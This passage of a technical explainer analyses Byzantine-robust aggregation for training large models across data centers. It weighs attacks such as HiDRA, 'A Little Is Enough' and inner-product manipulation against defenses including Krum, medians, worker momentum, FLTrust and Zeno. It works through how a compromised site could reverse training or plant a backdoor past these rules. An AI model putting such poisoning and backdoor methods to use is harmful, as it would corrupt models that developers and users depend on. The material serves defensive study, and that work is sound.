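Xie and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. They made 12 workers bad for the median and 11 for Krum, the most that each rule is supposed to tolerate. Krum failed with $\epsilon$ as high as 1 but withstood the attack at 10. That explains why Blanchard and colleagues, who tested very long reversed gradients, had found Krum safe against them. The median failed at every positive $\epsilon$, and training stalled even when the bad workers sent zeros. By comparison, 11 bad workers with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would shrink a plain average to $(14 - 1.1)/25$, or about half, of the honest one, which would slow training but not stop it.

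*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) puts both attacks into one formula. Every bad worker sends

$$\bar{g} + \zeta a$$

where $\bar{g}$ is an estimate of the true gradient, $a$ is the direction of the push and $\zeta$ its strength. For "A Little Is Enough", $a$ is minus the standard deviation of each parameter, and a typical $\zeta$ is 1. For inner-product manipulation, $a = -\bar{g}$, and a typical $\zeta$ is 1.1, so the bad workers send $-0.1\bar{g}$.

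### Why a large model gives the attacker more room

Shifting one parameter by $z\sigma$ is harmless, but shifting all $d$ parameters by $z\sigma$ produces a total shift of length $z\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For 12 billion parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 110,000.

Rules based on distance don't catch this because honest updates are just as far apart. If every entry varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance between two honest updates is about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The distance between a shifted update and an honest one is about

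$$\sqrt{1+z^2}\;\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

For any $z$ below 1, the bad update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other.

The attack is easy to detect, however, along the direction of the attacker's shift. Honest updates vary by only about $\sigma$ in that direction, while with $z = 0.1$ and 12 billion parameters, the bad updates are 11,000 standard deviations out. Some rules search for such a direction by finding the line along which the updates vary most. If the variance along that line is too high compared with that of honest updates, they reduce the weight of the updates farthest out and repeat the search. The error of these rules has an upper bound that doesn't grow with $d$.

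Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, found a way around these rules that exploits how long they take to search for the line. Finding it exactly takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, and the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a million parameters would take almost five years. Programmers therefore cut the updates into chunks of, say, 1,000 parameters and run the rule on each chunk separately.

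The attack, HiDRA, also treats each chunk separately. All the bad workers send the same values, shifted against the honest average as far as possible while keeping the variance below the threshold, so the rule removes nothing. If each of $c$ chunks has an error of length $e$, the whole update has an error of $e\sqrt{c}$. A model with 12 billion parameters has 12 million chunks, so the error is about 3,500 times that of one chunk.

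When attackers controlled 20 of 100 workers, the HiDRA attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94 to 7 percent. It lowered accuracy by 70 points on FashionMNIST and 62 on CIFAR-10, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5. When the attackers could see only their own workers' updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 26 points. The models had between 320,000 and 1.7 million parameters. Choudhary and colleagues did not try to hide the attack, and they say a defense designed for it could recognize it.

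To close this gap, a rule has to search all the parameters together. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents RandEigen, a rule that keeps the strong error limit and runs in almost linear time. With only a few workers, the search takes little compute anyway, because a program can find the line from the inner products between the $n$ updates.

### Worker momentum exposes repeated pushes

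"A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation both depend on noise to hide a push that is too small to stand out in any one round. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the noise by having each worker send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i$$

The server then applies a robust rule to the $m_i$. An honest worker's noise is independent from round to round, so averaging reduces its standard deviation by a factor of

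$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

This is 0.23 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.07 for $\beta = 0.99$. A push that stays the same every round doesn't shrink, so an attacker who used to hide one standard deviation from the mean is now 4.4 standard deviations away with $\beta = 0.9$, or 14 with $\beta = 0.99$. To stay hidden, the attacker has to reduce the push by the same factor.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule with their guarantee, combined with this kind of momentum, lets training converge despite the attack. After $T$ rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is roughly

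$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{f}{n}\right)}$$

leaving out constants. It goes to zero as training continues, which no method without memory can guarantee. The proof assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution.

They tested this by training the image classifier ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Without momentum, the "A Little Is Enough" attack with five bad workers significantly reduced accuracy for every robust rule they tried, including their own centered clipping. With momentum, nearly all the rules did better, and centered clipping came very close to the accuracy of a run without an attack. Centered clipping also did especially well against inner-product manipulation with 11 bad workers.

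The batches in this test had only 32 images per worker, which makes the noise large and the attacks strong. A data center computes each gradient on far more text, so an attacker has less noise to hide in. But in DiLoCo, the honest sites' outer gradients are nearly perpendicular, so their spread is about as large as the updates. A site could send a running average of its outer gradients, but the main DiLoCo experiment had only 128 exchanges. The average would cover about ten exchanges with $\beta = 0.9$ and most of the run with $\beta = 0.99$. DiLoCo's own momentum doesn't help because DiLoCo applies it after the merge, when the attacker's push is already part of the merged update.

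### Nearest-neighbor mixing for sites with different data

Momentum can't remove persistent differences between honest sites. Suppose the noise in a parameter has a standard deviation of 1, and differences in the sites' data add a fixed spread with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined standard deviation is 1.12 without momentum, 0.55 with $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.51 with $\beta = 0.99$. An attacker can still hide a push of about 0.5, however long the workers average.

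Nearest-neighbor mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule such as Krum or the median. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself.

In the example from the start of this section, the values are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.08 and a bad 0.9. Each worker's value becomes an average of four values.

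| Value | Four nearest, including itself | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 (bad) | 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 1.08 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.08, 1.2 | 1.045 |
| 1.2 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.08, 1.2 | 1.045 |

With mixing, Krum outputs 0.97 instead of 0.9, so its error falls from 0.145 to 0.075. If the bad worker sends −10, all four honest values become exactly 1.045, and Krum outputs that value. Mixing brings Krum and the medians close to the best possible guarantee for differing data, but it can't overcome the limit that applies to every method. It also becomes less effective as the number of bad workers grows, since up to $f$ of the $n-f$ updates in each average may be bad.

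Bucketing is a simpler alternative in which the server averages the updates within small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. If three of 20 workers are bad, averaging in pairs halves the variance of the noise but can raise the fraction of bad inputs from 15 to 30 percent, because each bad worker may spoil a different pair.

### Normalized momentum and Muon

Two papers from 2026 add a limit on the size of each step. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, call their method Byz-NSGDM. Workers send momentum, the server combines it with a robust rule into a vector $v$, and the model takes a step of fixed length $\gamma$:

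$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

An attacker can change the direction of this step but not its length. The fixed length helps in training neural networks because the loss often curves more sharply where the gradient is large, and a long step there can make training diverge. Bolatov and colleagues proved that after $K$ steps the expected length of the gradient at the best point is at most a term that shrinks like $K^{-1/4}$, plus $4\kappa\zeta$. Here $\zeta$ measures how much the honest workers' data differ, and $\kappa$ is a robustness coefficient based on plain rather than squared distances. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many steps, and the second does not shrink with more steps.

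The Byz-NSGDM experiments used 20 workers, three of them malicious, and applied nearest-neighbor mixing before every robust rule. Each worker had images of only a few digits from MNIST. When the malicious workers reversed their gradients, Byz-NSGDM reached 86 percent accuracy, while ordinary momentum reached 77 to 79 percent with a constant learning rate and 82 percent with a decreasing one. Against two other attacks, the three methods performed about equally well, at 88 to 96 percent.

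They also trained a small GPT model with about 0.4 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They tried three attacks, including "A Little Is Enough" with $z = 1$, against three robust rules. Byz-NSGDM's perplexity was between 10.1 and 10.7 in all nine combinations. The methods without normalization mostly did slightly worse, at around 11 to 12. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely characters out of 65, so none of these models had learned much. The main results don't include a run without an attack, so it's hard to tell how much damage the attacks did.

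*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) extends this approach to Muon, a newer optimizer that has done well on large language models. Muon treats each layer's momentum as a matrix and adjusts the matrix so that it stretches all directions about equally, which fixes the size of the step in each layer. In the robust version, workers again send momentum, and the server applies the robust rule before this adjustment.

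Malinovsky and colleagues tested a 38-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with four attacks and five repetitions. They also trained two image models, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, on CIFAR-10 with five attacks. Under attack, Muon gave higher accuracy and lower perplexity than ordinary and normalized gradient descent. In a separate comparison on TinyStories, it also gave lower perplexity than tuned AdamW. Muon often beats these optimizers without an attack, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to robustness.

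The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. As with Byz-NSGDM, it includes an error term for differing data that doesn't go away. According to the paper, the robust rule's error can in the worst case be half the average distance between honest updates. The proof also uses a measure of error that can be larger than the error's ordinary length, by a factor of up to 64 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Equalizing the directions could also help an attacker in principle, because a small push in a direction that the honest momentum hardly uses can grow to the same size as the update in other directions.

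This language model has 38 million parameters, about 100 times as many as the GPT model that Bolatov and colleagues used, but about 1/300 as many as the 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four regions.

### Do the guarantees cover backdoors?

The convergence theorems for robust rules don't rule out backdoors. They guarantee only that the honest workers' loss will keep improving until training is near a point where the gradient of that loss is small. A model with a backdoor can meet this condition as well as a clean one, because the trigger never appears in the honest data, so the model's response to it doesn't affect the honest loss. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) had already argued that convergence isn't enough in high dimensions, since a neural network's loss has many places where training can settle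 and an attacker can influence which one it reaches. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as an open problem, separate from the attacks they defend against.

A limit on the distance from the honest average doesn't rule out backdoors. In experiments by Baruch and colleagues, a change of a fifth of a standard deviation per parameter was enough to plant one. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments changed each batch's gradient by far less than ordinary noise does.

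Small errors also add up over a run, even with momentum. In Karimireddy and colleagues' proof, the learning rate for a run of $T$ rounds shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, and the error that the robust rule allows per round shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. An attacker who uses the whole allowance in the same direction every time can move the weights by an amount proportional to

$$T \times T^{-1/2} \times T^{-1/4} = T^{1/4}$$

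A run that is 16 times as long therefore allows twice as much movement. Honest gradients counteract the movement only if it makes the model worse on honest data, so an attacker planting a backdoor will choose a direction that doesn't.

Robust rules can still make a backdoor harder to plant. They block the greatly enlarged updates used in model replacement, so the attacker has to work over many rounds, with a recent copy of the weights each time. Momentum and evenly shuffled data reduce what the attacker can add per round. But nobody knows the smallest push that can plant a backdoor in a large language model, so operators can't choose a rule and a value of $f$ that would keep one out.

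## Can robust aggregation work with only a few sites?

Most experiments on robust rules use 20 workers or more, but a company that trains one model at several data centers may have only three sites. The table applies the rules' counting conditions to small numbers of sites, each sending one update. Columns two to five show how many bad sites each rule tolerates. The next column gives the smallest robustness coefficient $\kappa$ that any rule can have with one bad site, which is $1/(n-2)$. The last column shows how much of the run's computation operators discard by rejecting one honest site's update.

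| Sites | Median, trimmed mean | Clipping, automatic radius | Krum | Bulyan | Best possible $\kappa$, one bad site | Computation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 14% |

### Two sites

Suppose two sites send −1 and 1 for some parameter, and one of them is bad. A rule that treats the sites alike can't identify the bad one. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this holds even if operators know that honest sites always agree exactly.

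*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) gives a short proof that no aggregation rule can guarantee a useful result when at least half the sites are bad. Suppose one of two sites is bad, the first sends −1 and the second sends 1, and a useful output must be within 0.5 of the honest value. Since either site could be the honest one, the output would have to be within 0.5 of both −1 and 1, which is impossible. Choosing the output at random doesn't help, because if it met each requirement at least two-thirds of the time, it would have to meet both at once at least one-third of the time. The same proof covers larger groups, such as four sites with two bad.

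A company with two sites can limit the damage by taking the median of the two sites' updates and zero for each parameter. A parameter then stays where it is if the sites disagree about its direction, and otherwise moves by the smaller of the two amounts. An attacker at one site can stop a parameter from moving, but can't reverse the honest site's update or make it larger. But noise makes honest sites disagree too. Where the noise is much larger than the signal, they disagree about the direction almost half the time, so nearly half of those parameters wouldn't move in a given round.

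### Three sites

With three sites, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, which leaves the median. Suppose the honest sites send 1.0 and 1.4, which average 1.2. If the attacker sends 1.1, the output is 1.1. Sending −50 makes it 1.0, and sending 50 makes it 1.4. The attacker can choose any output from 1.0 to 1.4, but nothing outside that range. The largest possible error is 0.2, the same as each honest value's distance from the average, so $\kappa$ is 1. The table shows that no rule can do better with three sites.

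The attacker makes this choice for every parameter separately. They can select the first site's value for one parameter and the second site's for the next, and so build an update that neither site would have sent. They don't need to see the honest updates to do this, because a very large positive number always selects the higher honest value and a very large negative number the lower one. (Operators would easily notice such numbers, so a careful attacker would send less extreme ones.)

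This does little harm where the honest sites nearly agree. But suppose the true gradient for a parameter is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The honest sites might send 0.9 and −0.7, and the attacker can select −0.7. If the noise is normally distributed, the lower of two values is on average $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, standard deviations below the mean. An attacker who selects it every time gets an average output of

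$$0.1 - 0.56 = -0.46$$

so the parameter moves in the wrong direction more than four times as fast as honest training would move it in the right one.

By this calculation, the attacker can reverse the average movement of any parameter whose true gradient is less than 0.56 times the noise. If all parameters have the same ratio of signal to noise, this happens when the cosine of the angle between two honest updates is below about 0.24. DiLoCo's outer gradients are nearly perpendicular, so their cosine is well below that, though the Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the embedding was often an exception. A median over three DiLoCo sites could therefore let an attacker reverse the training of most of the model. A median offers more protection when sites exchange gradients at every step, because those gradients contain less noise.

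Differences between the sites' data cause a separate problem. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the final error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

where $B$ again measures how much the honest gradients' disagreement grows with their length. With one bad site out of three, $B$ must be less than 1. Leaving out the fixed part of the disagreement, this means that the two honest sites' gradients, each computed on all of the site's data, must always form an acute angle. With seven sites, $B$ can be as high as 2.2. A company that shuffles its data evenly across three sites should easily meet the condition, but one that keeps each country's data at a different site might not.

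A rule that rejects one update in every round wastes a third of the computation even when all three sites are honest. The average of the remaining two updates has 50 percent more variance than the average of all three. If progress depends on the amount of data used, a 90-day run would take 135 days. The median wastes less. With normally distributed noise, its variance is 35 percent higher than that of the three-update average, so the run would take about 121 days.

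### Splitting each site into several workers

Operators can raise $n$ by having several groups of chips at each site send separate updates. Three sites with three groups each make nine workers, enough for Krum to tolerate three bad ones. But an attacker who takes over a site's server, or an unprotected link, can corrupt all of that site's updates together. Operators therefore have to set $f = 3$ to tolerate one bad site. The best possible coefficient is then

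$$\frac{f}{n-2f} = \frac{3}{9-6} = 1$$

which is the same as for three sites that each send one update. If operators set $f = 1$ because they expect one failure at a time, a single compromised site breaks the assumption. With two sites, half the workers can always go bad together, however many groups there are. Bulyan can't protect three sites either, because it needs fewer than a quarter of the workers to be bad.

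In Google's 12-billion-parameter run, three of the eight learners were in the West. If an attacker controlled those three, the median could tolerate them, but Krum can tolerate only two bad learners out of eight, and Bulyan only one. The best possible $\kappa$ for three bad learners out of eight is 1.5. If the learners in each of the four regions averaged their updates first, the aggregation rule would have four inputs, at most one of them bad, and the best possible $\kappa$ would fall to 0.5. But the one learner in the Midwest would then count as much as the three in the West combined.

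Splitting a site into groups does help against independent failures. A faulty chip corrupts only its own group's update, and the rule can compare that update with the others from the same site. But splitting adds traffic on the long links, because three groups send three updates instead of one.

### Checking updates against trusted data

An operator with some trusted data can judge each update without relying on a majority. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give each update $u$ a score:

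$$\text{Score}(u) = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \eta u) - \rho\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a small batch of trusted examples, and $\rho$ sets a penalty for long updates. An update scores well if applying it would reduce the loss. The server discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws the examples only after all the updates have arrived, so the attacker can't tailor an update to them.

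Zeno needs only one honest worker, provided that $b$ is at least the number of bad ones. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, it did better than the median and Krum when most of the workers were faulty, even though each scoring batch had only four images. However, setting $b$ too high is costly with few sites. The part of Zeno's proven error limit that comes from noise is proportional to

$$\frac{(b-f+1)(n-f)}{(n-b)^2}$$

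For three sites with one bad, this is 0.5 if operators discard one update and 4 if they discard two.

The same researchers adapted the method to asynchronous training, where the server can't rank updates because they arrive one at a time. In the version that Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) describe in *Zeno++*, the server computes a gradient $v$ on trusted data and rescales each incoming update $g$ to the same length. It accepts the update if

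$$\eta\,\langle v, g\rangle - \rho\lVert g\rVert^2 \ge -\eta\epsilon$$

where $\langle v,g\rangle$ is the inner product and $\epsilon$ makes the test more lenient. Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, the test is really about the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,g) \ge \frac{\rho}{\eta} - \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The experiments used $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. With these settings, an update slightly past perpendicular to $v$ still passes when $v$ has length 1. Once the length of $v$ falls below about 0.31, every update passes, even one pointing in the opposite direction. The rescaling keeps such an update short, but operators would still need to lower $\epsilon$ as gradients shrink.

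Zeno++ made reasonable progress on CIFAR-10 when eight of ten workers sent reversed gradients ten times the normal length. The server held 2,500 trusted images, which were too few to train a good model on their own. But Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients. In a run with three honest sites, that would waste as much computation as losing one and a half sites.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, weight the updates instead of accepting or rejecting them. The server trains on its own small "root" dataset to get a reference update $g_0$. Each worker's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes a weighted average:

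$$g = \frac{\sum_i T_i\,\dfrac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr)$$

A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with FLTrust, using 100 root images, had an error rate of 20 percent when 20 of 100 clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust. A plain average gave 16 percent without an attack, and the median gave 82 percent under the same attack. FLTrust withstood the attack with up to 60 percent of clients malicious.

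The root data have to resemble the training data. When 60 percent of the root images came from one of the ten classes, the error rate under attack rose to 68 percent, and with 80 percent from one class, the model did no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root data. Their proof gives little assurance for large models, because its error bound grows with $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $m$ is the number of root examples. For 12 billion parameters and 100 examples, that factor is about 11,000.

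FLTrust has a further weakness in DiLoCo, where even honest outer gradients would have cosines near zero with the reference. Suppose two honest sites each have a cosine of 0.05. An attacker who has obtained the root data can send an update with a cosine of 0.5, which gives it 83 percent of the total weight. Most of that update's length can point in any direction perpendicular to the reference, so the merged update contains a component 0.72 times as long as the reference in a direction the attacker chose.

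All three methods also require the machine that holds the trusted data to be secure. None of them reliably catches backdoors, because a malicious update can still score well on ordinary examples. FLTrust kept the success rate of one backdoor attack to 3 percent or less, but that attack relied on greatly enlarged updates, which an attacker hardly needs when there are only three sites.

### Using a site's own training as the reference

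Each site can also treat its own computation as the trusted reference. *Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data* (Jin, He and Dai, 2019) uses no central server. Every worker keeps its own model, requests the others' weights, decides which to accept, averages those with its own, and takes a training step on its own data. An honest worker can do this no matter how many of the others are bad, because at worst it rejects all their weights and trains alone.

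They give two ways to decide. If a worker knows that at most $f$ others are bad, it accepts the $n-f-1$ models closest to its own. If it doesn't know $f$, worker $i$ accepts the weights $\theta_j$ only if they pass two tests:

$$\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert \le \frac{\delta}{t+1}, \qquad \langle \nabla L_i(\theta_j),\, \theta_i - \theta_j\rangle \ge 0$$

The first test limits the distance between the models, and the limit shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. The second test uses the gradient of worker $i$'s own loss, computed at the other worker's weights. If the loss is convex, a model that passes this test is at least as good on worker $i$'s data as worker $i$'s own model.

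If the loss is $\theta^2/2$ and the worker's own weight is 2, an offered weight of 1 passes the second test, because $1 \times (2-1) = 1$. A weight of 3 fails, because $3 \times (2-3) = -3$. But the test can also reject useful models. A weight of −1 fails, because $-1 \times (2+1) = -3$, even though its loss is lower than the worker's own.

Jin and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST with a simple linear classifier and 50 workers, up to 45 of them malicious. Both gave better results than training alone. The first got worse quickly when more workers were malicious than it assumed. The second came within about 2 percentage points of a run with only honest workers, even without the distance test. The attackers added random noise, sent random numbers, or reversed their own weights, so none tried to steer the honest models gradually.

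With three sites, an attacker could do that quite easily against the first method. Suppose the honest sites have weights of 1.0 and 1.4, and each accepts the model closest to its own. The attacker sends 0.61 to the first site and 1.79 to the second. Each is slightly closer than the other honest site's weight, so both sites accept the attacker's model. After each site averages that model with its own, their weights are about 0.8 and 1.6, twice as far apart as before. The proof for this method doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes that any bad model a site accepts differs from the site's own only by random noise that averages to zero. Both proofs also assume a bowl-shaped loss.

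This approach leaves the company with several models instead of one. But engineers could also use the second test in a run with a syncer. Each learner would check the weights it receives against its own loss before installing them, which requires one gradient computation. This could catch a syncer that sends obviously damaged weights, but not one that adds a backdoor.

### Comparing a site with its own past

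A server can also compare each site's new update with that site's earlier ones. Kardam, a 2018 method by Damaskinos and colleagues, measures how much a worker's gradient has changed compared with how far the model has moved:

$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

Kardam rejects gradients for which this number is unusually high. It requires that fewer than a third of the workers be bad, so tolerating one bad site takes at least four sites. It also has to identify each sender reliably, which authentication with separate keys makes possible. When Xie and colleagues compared Kardam with Zeno++, Kardam rejected all the bad gradients but also nearly 99 percent of the honest ones. Their test allowed bad workers to send many updates in a row, which violates one of Kardam's assumptions.

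A simpler check would limit how far an update $x_i$ may be from the site's previous accepted one, $v_i$:

$$\lVert x_i - v_i\rVert \le r$$

Limiting how much a site's update can differ from its previous one to some distance $r$ works only if the site was honest at the start, and an attacker can get around the limit by changing the updates gradually. If $r$ is a tenth of an update's length, the attacker needs 20 rounds to reverse the update's direction. If a site's successive outer gradients are nearly perpendicular, even honest ones differ by about 1.4 times their length, so $r$ has to be at least that high and the attacker needs only two rounds. The check is better suited to catching sudden faults, such as a broken chip that makes an update far too long.

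### When sites miss a merge

A robust rule can use only the updates that arrive in time, so the quorum matters more than the number of sites in the run. If five sites take part but the syncer waits for only three updates, the rule may have to work with $n = 3$, and the bad site may be one of the three. With Decoupled DiLoCo's usual quorum of one, $n$ can fall to 1.

To tolerate $f$ bad sites with the median, the syncer must wait for at least $2f+1$ updates. If the run must also continue when $f$ sites are silent, it needs $3f+1$ sites in total. Tolerating one bad site therefore takes four sites and a quorum of three. By the same calculation, Krum needs six sites and Bulyan eight. In a run with only three sites, an attacker who controls one can delay a message from another. The syncer then either stops or merges two updates without being able to tell which is bad.

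### What a single owner can do

In federated learning, the server can't see the clients' private data, so it has to judge an update only by its values. A company that owns all its sites can share the training data, software and random seeds among them. If two sites' updates conflict, another trusted machine can recompute one of them from the same starting weights and compare the results, which resolves the conflict without a majority.

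Decoupled DiLoCo's event tape already records much of what engineers would need to recompute a disputed update. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, they can use the tape to replay a run with bit-for-bit identical results, even though the original run depended on unpredictable delays. They would have to keep the tape where the suspected site can't alter it. Recomputing an update takes as much work as the original computation, but only disputed updates need it. If operators dispute one update in every hundred, the extra work is about 1 percent of the run's computation.

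## What does robust aggregation cost at billions of parameters?

A robust rule needs more arithmetic, memory and network traffic than a plain average, and it wastes some of the honest workers' training. The overhead depends mainly on whether $n$ counts sites or chips. The arithmetic is trivial for a few sites, even with a trillion parameters, but with 10,000 chips some rules would need more arithmetic than the training itself.

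### Running times

The table shows how the number of operations grows with the number of workers $n$ and the number of parameters $d$, for models with far more parameters than workers.

| Rule | Operations grow like |
|---|---|
| Plain average | $nd$ |
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | $nd\log n$ |
| Centered clipping, geometric median | $nd$ for each step |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, nearest-neighbor mixing | $n^2d$ |
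| Exact search for the line of greatest variance | $fd^3$ |
| RandEigen | $nd\log d$ |

The median's extra factor comes from sorting. Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, so its computation grows with $n^2$. Bulyan repeats Krum's selection many times but can reuse the same distances, so it needs little more computation. The last two rows come from *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* and omit constants and some logarithms. Programmers cut updates into chunks because of the $d^3$ in the exact search, and the HiDRA attack exploited this chunking.

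Reducing the number of inputs before applying a robust aggregation rule also saves time. *DETOX* does this by having several workers repeat the same computation and then filtering their results, so the running time grows almost in proportion to $n$.

### Five sites or 10,000 workers?

Take a model with a trillion parameters and five sites that each send one update. Krum has to compute ten distances. For each entry of a pair, it subtracts, squares and adds, so the total is

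$$10 \times 3 \times 10^{12} = 3 \times 10^{13}$$

operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a step processes 10 million tokens, that is $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or two million times as many as Krum needs. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If they use a twentieth, Krum still adds only a thousandth of a percent.

Memory isn't a problem either. Five updates at 2 bytes per entry take up 10 terabytes, which fits on 125 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Each GPU can read its whole memory in about 25 milliseconds.

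With 10,000 workers there are about 50 million pairs, and Krum needs $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, two and a half times as many as the training step. Storing the workers' updates separately would take 20,000 terabytes. Even 10,000 newer GPUs with 192 gigabytes each have less than a tenth of that combined.

In ordinary training, those updates never all exist at once. No single chip can hold a trillion-parameter model, so each stores a small part of the weights and fetches the rest one layer at a time. Each chip adds its gradient for a layer to the common total, then deletes its own copy. The median and the trimmed mean could still work layer by layer. But Krum's choice depends on distances computed across every layer, and the chips have deleted the gradients by the time those distances are complete. They could compute the gradients twice, once for the distances and once for the output,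 but that would roughly double the computation needed for training.

The waste from rejected updates, by contrast, shrinks as the number of workers grows, because one rejected update matters far less among 10,000 workers than among five sites. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, proved a similar result for multi-Bulyan, a version of Bulyan that averages more of the updates. With $n$ workers, $f$ of them assumed bad, it learns at $(n-f)/n$ times the speed of plain averaging, which is 86 percent with seven sites and one assumed bad, and 99 percent with 10,000 workers and 100 assumed bad.

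| Cost for a trillion parameters | 5 sites | 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Krum's arithmetic, compared with a training step | 0.00005% | 250% |
| Memory for all the separate updates | 10 TB | 20,000 TB |
| Sent by each worker if everyone gets every update | 8 TB | 20,000 TB |
| Sent by each worker if each one combines a slice | 3.2 TB | 4 TB |
| Computation lost by rejecting one honest update | 20% | 0.01% |

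### Why these rules break all-reduce

A ring all-reduce passes partial sums from site to site. A site that receives only the sum of two others' values can't work out the median of all three. Passing medians instead of sums doesn't work either. The groups (1, 2, 9), (3, 8, 9) and (1, 2, 3) have medians 2, 8 and 2, whose median is 2, but the median of all nine numbers is 3.

Centered clipping comes closest to working in a ring, because it is a sum with one term per worker. If all the sites know the reference vector, each could clip its own update and add the result to the ring's partial sums. But a malicious site would skip the clipping, and the next site couldn't tell, so a trusted machine has to do it. Otsuka and colleagues note that this machine can handle updates one at a time, so it needs memory for only the reference vector, a running total and the current update, even with 10,000 workers.

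For the other rules, the simplest solution is for each site to send its update to every other site and run the rule itself. Each site then sends and receives $(n-1)d$ numbers. With five sites and a trillion parameters, that is 8 terabytes, which takes 3.6 hours at 5 Gbps.

This arrangement is also vulnerable to rounding differences between sites. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes that rules such as Multi-Krum are discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the input can change which updates the rule selects. If two updates have almost the same Krum score, a rounding difference could lead two sites to pick different ones, and their copies of the model would no longer match. The paper's remedy is to use integer arithmetic, process the updates in a fixed order and break ties in a fixed way. A prototype with ten machines, three of them malicious, passed all 16 tests.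 The remedy makes the honest machines agree on an answer, but the answer's accuracy still depends on the rule.

### One slice per site

Sites can avoid most of the extra traffic by using the robust rule inside a butterfly all-reduce, where each site combines one of the update's $n$ slices and sends back the result. In total, each site sends

$$\underbrace{\frac{n-1}{n}\,d}_{\text{slices}} + \underbrace{\frac{n-1}{n}\,d}_{\text{results}} = \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,d$$

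numbers, exactly as many as in a ring all-reduce. With five sites that is 1.6 times the size of an update instead of 4 times, and the transfer takes 1.4 hours instead of 3.6. With two sites there is no difference. Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer already runs in several shards that merge by all-reduce, so engineers could make this change there without sending more data.

The median and trimmed mean work on slices without any changes, since they treat each parameter separately. Krum needs distances between whole updates, but squared distances add up across slices:

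$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \lVert x[s] - y[s]\rVert^2$$

where $x[s]$ is slice $s$ of the update $x$. For example, the squared distance between (1, 2) and (4, 6) is 9 from the first entry plus 16 from the second. Each site computes the distances for its own slice and sends them to the others. All the sites add them up, find the same winner and send out their slices of that update. For five sites this means exchanging ten extra numbers each. Running Krum separately on every slice would save even that, but the output could then combine slices from different updates, and an attacker could hide a separate error in each slice.

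### Catching a dishonest aggregator

Dividing the work creates a new risk, because a malicious site can ignore the robust rule and return any numbers it likes for its slice. With five sites, it would control a fifth of the model's parameters without having to get past the rule.

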